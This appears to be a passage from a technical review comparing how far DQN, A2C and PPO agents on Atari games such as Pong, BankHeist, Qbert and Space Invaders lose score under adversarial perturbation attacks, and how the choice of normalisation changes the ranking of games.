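Schulman and colleagues list a random return of −20.4 for Pong. The Maryland group's DQN agent fell from 21 to −10, losing 31 of the 41.4 points that separated it from random play, or 75 per cent. The random return for Seaquest, a shooting game, is 110. The group's A2C agent fell from 1,752 to 356, losing 1,396 of the 1,642 points that separated it from random play, or 85 per cent. The same loss is 80 per cent of the clean return.

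The table applies the formula to the FGSM results in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* and adds the paper's BankHeist results. The random returns for Pong, Seaquest and Breakout come from Schulman and colleagues. The others come from *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2015 paper by Mnih and colleagues that introduced the larger DQN network.

| Game | Random return | DQN: loss and budget | A2C: loss and budget |
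|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.4 | 75% at 0.0002 | 59% at 0.0005 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | not tested | 76% at 0.0005 |
| Freeway | 0 | 65% at 0.0003 | not tested |
| Seaquest | 110 | 65% at 0.0005 | 85% at 0.005 |
| RoadRunner | 12 | 63% at 0.0005 | 73% at 0.002 |
| Tutankham | 11 | 91% at 0.00075 | 48% at 0.001 |
| Alien | 228 | 58% at 0.00075 | 40% at 0.001 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 45% at 0.001 | not tested |
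| BankHeist | 14 | not tested | 21% at 0.0039; 44% at 0.0118 |

The losses were measured at different attack budgets, so their sizes alone don't rank the games. We can still rank one game above another if it lost more at an equal or smaller budget, assuming that a larger budget never does much less harm. This assumption roughly holds for FGSM. For example, Tekgul and Marchal's ordinary DQN agent scored −21 on Pong at a budget of 0.01 and −19.9 at 0.02, so the larger budget did less harm by only about one point.

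For A2C, this rule ranks the games from most to least fragile as Breakout, Pong, Tutankham, Alien and BankHeist. RoadRunner falls somewhere between Breakout and BankHeist. Seaquest was more fragile than BankHeist, but its large budget prevents a comparison with the rest. For DQN, Pong was more fragile than every other game except possibly Tutankham. Boxing was the least fragile of the seven, followed by Alien.

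Pong and Tutankham therefore rank above Alien with both algorithms. The paper does not state how many agents were trained per game, so a different training run could change some of these rankings.

### BankHeist against Pong

In BankHeist the player drives a getaway car through a maze, robs banks and avoids the police. The Maryland group's ordinary A2C agent scored 1,228 without an attack. Under the 2017 objective, which makes the preferred action less likely, it still averaged 972 over 50 episodes at a budget of 1/255 and 697 at 3/255.

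The group's A2C agent for Pong lost 59 per cent at a budget of 0.0005. The BankHeist agent lost less at a budget almost 24 times as large. The group used a 30-step version of the attack on the protected agents that other laboratories had trained, but doesn't specify whether it also used that version on the BankHeist agent. If it did, the BankHeist agent withstood a stronger method as well as a larger budget.

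However, the learned attack PA-AD reduced its return to 436 at 1/255 and 284 at 3/255, normalised losses of 65 and 78 per cent. On Pong, PA-AD caused an 82 per cent loss at 0.0005.

BankHeist agents also looked much less robust in another laboratory's tests. In 2020, Oikarinen and colleagues found that perturbations of 1/255 reduced their ordinary DQN agent's score to 0 and left their A3C agent with only 18 per cent of its return. Those agents always chose their top-ranked action, while the Maryland group's A2C agent sampled its actions. The game alone evidently doesn't determine how much an agent loses.

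### Qbert, Space Invaders and Beam Rider

Qiaoben and colleagues attacked DQN, A2C and PPO agents on Pong and three games missing from the table above. In Qbert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours, and in Beam Rider the player shoots at approaching spacecraft. The one-step perturbation was proportional to the gradient, like the second version that Huang and colleagues tried in 2017. Its budget limits the root-mean-square change per input value, so single pixels can change by more than the budget.

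The table uses the results for the 2017 objective for DQN and A2C, and the results for an attack that moves the action probabilities as far as possible from their original values for PPO. The random returns for Qbert, Beam Rider and Space Invaders are 157, 354 and 179, again from Schulman and colleagues.

| Game | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% at 0.004 | 101% at 0.008 | 95% at 0.001 |
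| Qbert | 99% at 0.007 | 100% at 0.006 | 99% at 0.002 |
| Space Invaders | 130% at 0.012 | 115% at 0.014 | 96% at 0.014 |
| Beam Rider | 109% at 0.014 | 100% at 0.014 | 89% at 0.008 |

Most of these agents had no skill left, so only the PPO scores can be used to rank the games. PPO fell from 20.6 to −18.5 on Pong and from 16,999 to 331 on Qbert. It lost less on Beam Rider, even at a larger attack budget, so it was more robust on that game. The small difference between Qbert and Space Invaders means little, because each figure averages only five episodes.

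For all three algorithms, Qiaoben and colleagues gave Pong and Qbert smaller budgets than the two shooting games. They may have found that the shooting games needed larger ones, but they don't explain the choice.

Agents playing Qbert also did badly in tests with other methods. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) altered only a few pixels in selected frames, and changing two pixels reduced a DQN agent's return on Qbert from 10,000 to 0. *PGN* (2023), which trained a network to generate perturbations, used FGSM as a baseline. FGSM cut the return on Qbert from 5,460 to 225, a normalised loss of 99 per cent, compared with 85 per cent on Space Invaders.

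### Features that could make a game fragile

The explanations below are conjectures because no experiment has changed one feature of a game and measured the effect on an agent's robustness. Experiments have, however, tested parts of some of these explanations.

Results in Pong and Breakout depend on a few decisive moments, as the timed attacks of Lin and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues showed. In Breakout, five missed balls end the game, and Tekgul and Marchal found that attacked episodes often ended before their detector had processed enough actions to work properly.

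The timed attacks show that a few steps can account for most of the loss, but not that games where this happens fail under smaller perturbations. When the ball is about to arrive, the right action should be worth much more than the wrong one, and a wide gap in value is harder to close. An attacker who perturbs every frame may avoid this problem by making the agent waste its spare time earlier, while the gaps are still narrow.

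A Freeway agent needs to move forward nearly all the time. An agent that has learned to strongly prefer this action whatever it sees could be harder to attack, which may be why the PPO agent in Tekgul and Marchal's tests kept some of its score. But relying on one action could also make agents more vulnerable, because an attack that suppresses it stops all scoring. The Maryland group's DQN agent's score dropped from 34 to 12 at a budget of 0.0003. Always moving forward earns about 21, so the attack must have done more than make the agent ignore the cars.

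Tekgul and Marchal also noticed that attacks changed fewer of the agents' actions on Freeway than on Pong or Breakout, as few as 20 to 30 per cent in some episodes. They gave this as the reason their detector missed some attacks, but did not test whether it made the agents more robust.

Seaquest and Space Invaders have many enemies and frequent small rewards. One mistake rarely lowers the score much unless the agent loses a life, so the score might fall gradually as the perturbation budget grows. But a crowded screen also gives the agent more objects to misread. Huang and colleagues did not report whether their games with multiple enemies were more or less fragile than Pong.

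The noise controls give some support to the second possibility. On Space Invaders, Qiaoben and colleagues' random noise removed 89 per cent of DQN's lead over random play, 38 per cent of A2C's and 24 per cent of PPO's. On Pong, it lowered no agent's score by more than 0.6 points. But the noise was also larger on Space Invaders (0.012 to 0.014, compared with 0.001 to 0.008 on Pong), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the enemies.

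Redundant actions, such as the duplicates in Pong, should protect an agent, but nobody has measured how much. The protection can't be large in Pong, because it is among the most fragile games.

The number of available actions might matter more in BankHeist. The Maryland group's A2C agent had all 18 joystick actions, while the SA-DQN agent from Zhang's group had only six and scored about the same without an attack, 1,237 against 1,228. At least twelve of the actions are therefore unnecessary for playing at that level, so some of the changes the attack made to the A2C agent's actions may have been harmless. Training the same algorithm with six actions and with 18, then attacking both agents at the same budget, would test this.

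### How the measure changes the order

Random play is a reasonable zero point for skill, but an attacked agent can score below it and so lose more than 100 per cent of its lead over random play. In Pong, an agent with a perfect clean score can lose at most 101 per cent, because the minimum score of −21 is only 0.6 points below the random return. Qiaoben and colleagues' DQN agent for Space Invaders scored 509 without an attack, only 330 points above random play, so a drop to zero would be a loss of 154 per cent.

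*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* avoids losses above 100 per cent by replacing the random return with a fixed minimum score for the game. With −21 as the minimum for Pong and 0 for the others, this choice changes the order of the games for Qiaoben and colleagues' DQN agents:

| Game | Loss relative to random play | Loss relative to the minimum score |
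|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 130% | 84% |
| Beam Rider | 109% | 92% |
| Pong | 100% | 99% |
| Qbert | 99% | 97% |

Changing the measure moves Space Invaders from first place to last, although the agent's returns are the same. He and colleagues' 2026 results show a similar change. As a share of the clean return, their agents lost less on Space Invaders than on Pong, Qbert or Seaquest. Measured against random play, all four agents lost more than 100 per cent on Space Invaders, with DQN losing 107 per cent.

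The normalised loss is also less precise for a weak agent. If luck shifts the attacked return on Space Invaders by 50 points, the loss changes by 15 percentage points for an agent that scored 509 before the attack, but by only 3 for He and colleagues' PPO agent, which scored 1,653.

Scores without a low ceiling add to the uncertainty because they can vary greatly between episodes. Under FGSM, the Maryland group's A2C agent averaged 86 points on Breakout with a standard deviation of 104. The group ran 1,000 episodes, so the standard error is about 3 points. With ten episodes it would have been 33 points, or 9 percentage points of normalised loss, and Breakout's lead over Pong would have been much less certain.

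A better measure would be the budget at which an agent loses half of its lead over random play. It would not depend on how far below random play a score can fall, and it would avoid comparing agents that have all collapsed. Computing it requires returns at several small budgets for every game. The comparisons mostly plot these returns as curves without giving the numbers, if they report them at all.

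### Places that hold across studies

Pong comes closest to ranking consistently among the games that lost most. It was near the top for losses with both DQN and A2C in the Maryland group's tests, and PPO lost nearly everything on it at an attack size of 0.001 in Qiaoben and colleagues' test. But the 2021 change to Oikarinen and colleagues' A3C network suggests that Pong's fragility also depends on the network.

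Qbert agents lost about 99 per cent or more with all four algorithms tested by He and colleagues and all three tested by Qiaoben and colleagues. None of these results is known to come from a budget below 0.002, so they don't show whether Qbert agents lose more or less than Pong agents at the small budgets where the games differ most.

BankHeist held up best for the Maryland group's A2C agents and for Oikarinen and colleagues' ordinary A3C agents in 2020, though in the 2020 test its advantage over RoadRunner was only five percentage points. The rankings of Seaquest and Space Invaders change with the attack budget, the clean score and the choice of zero point.
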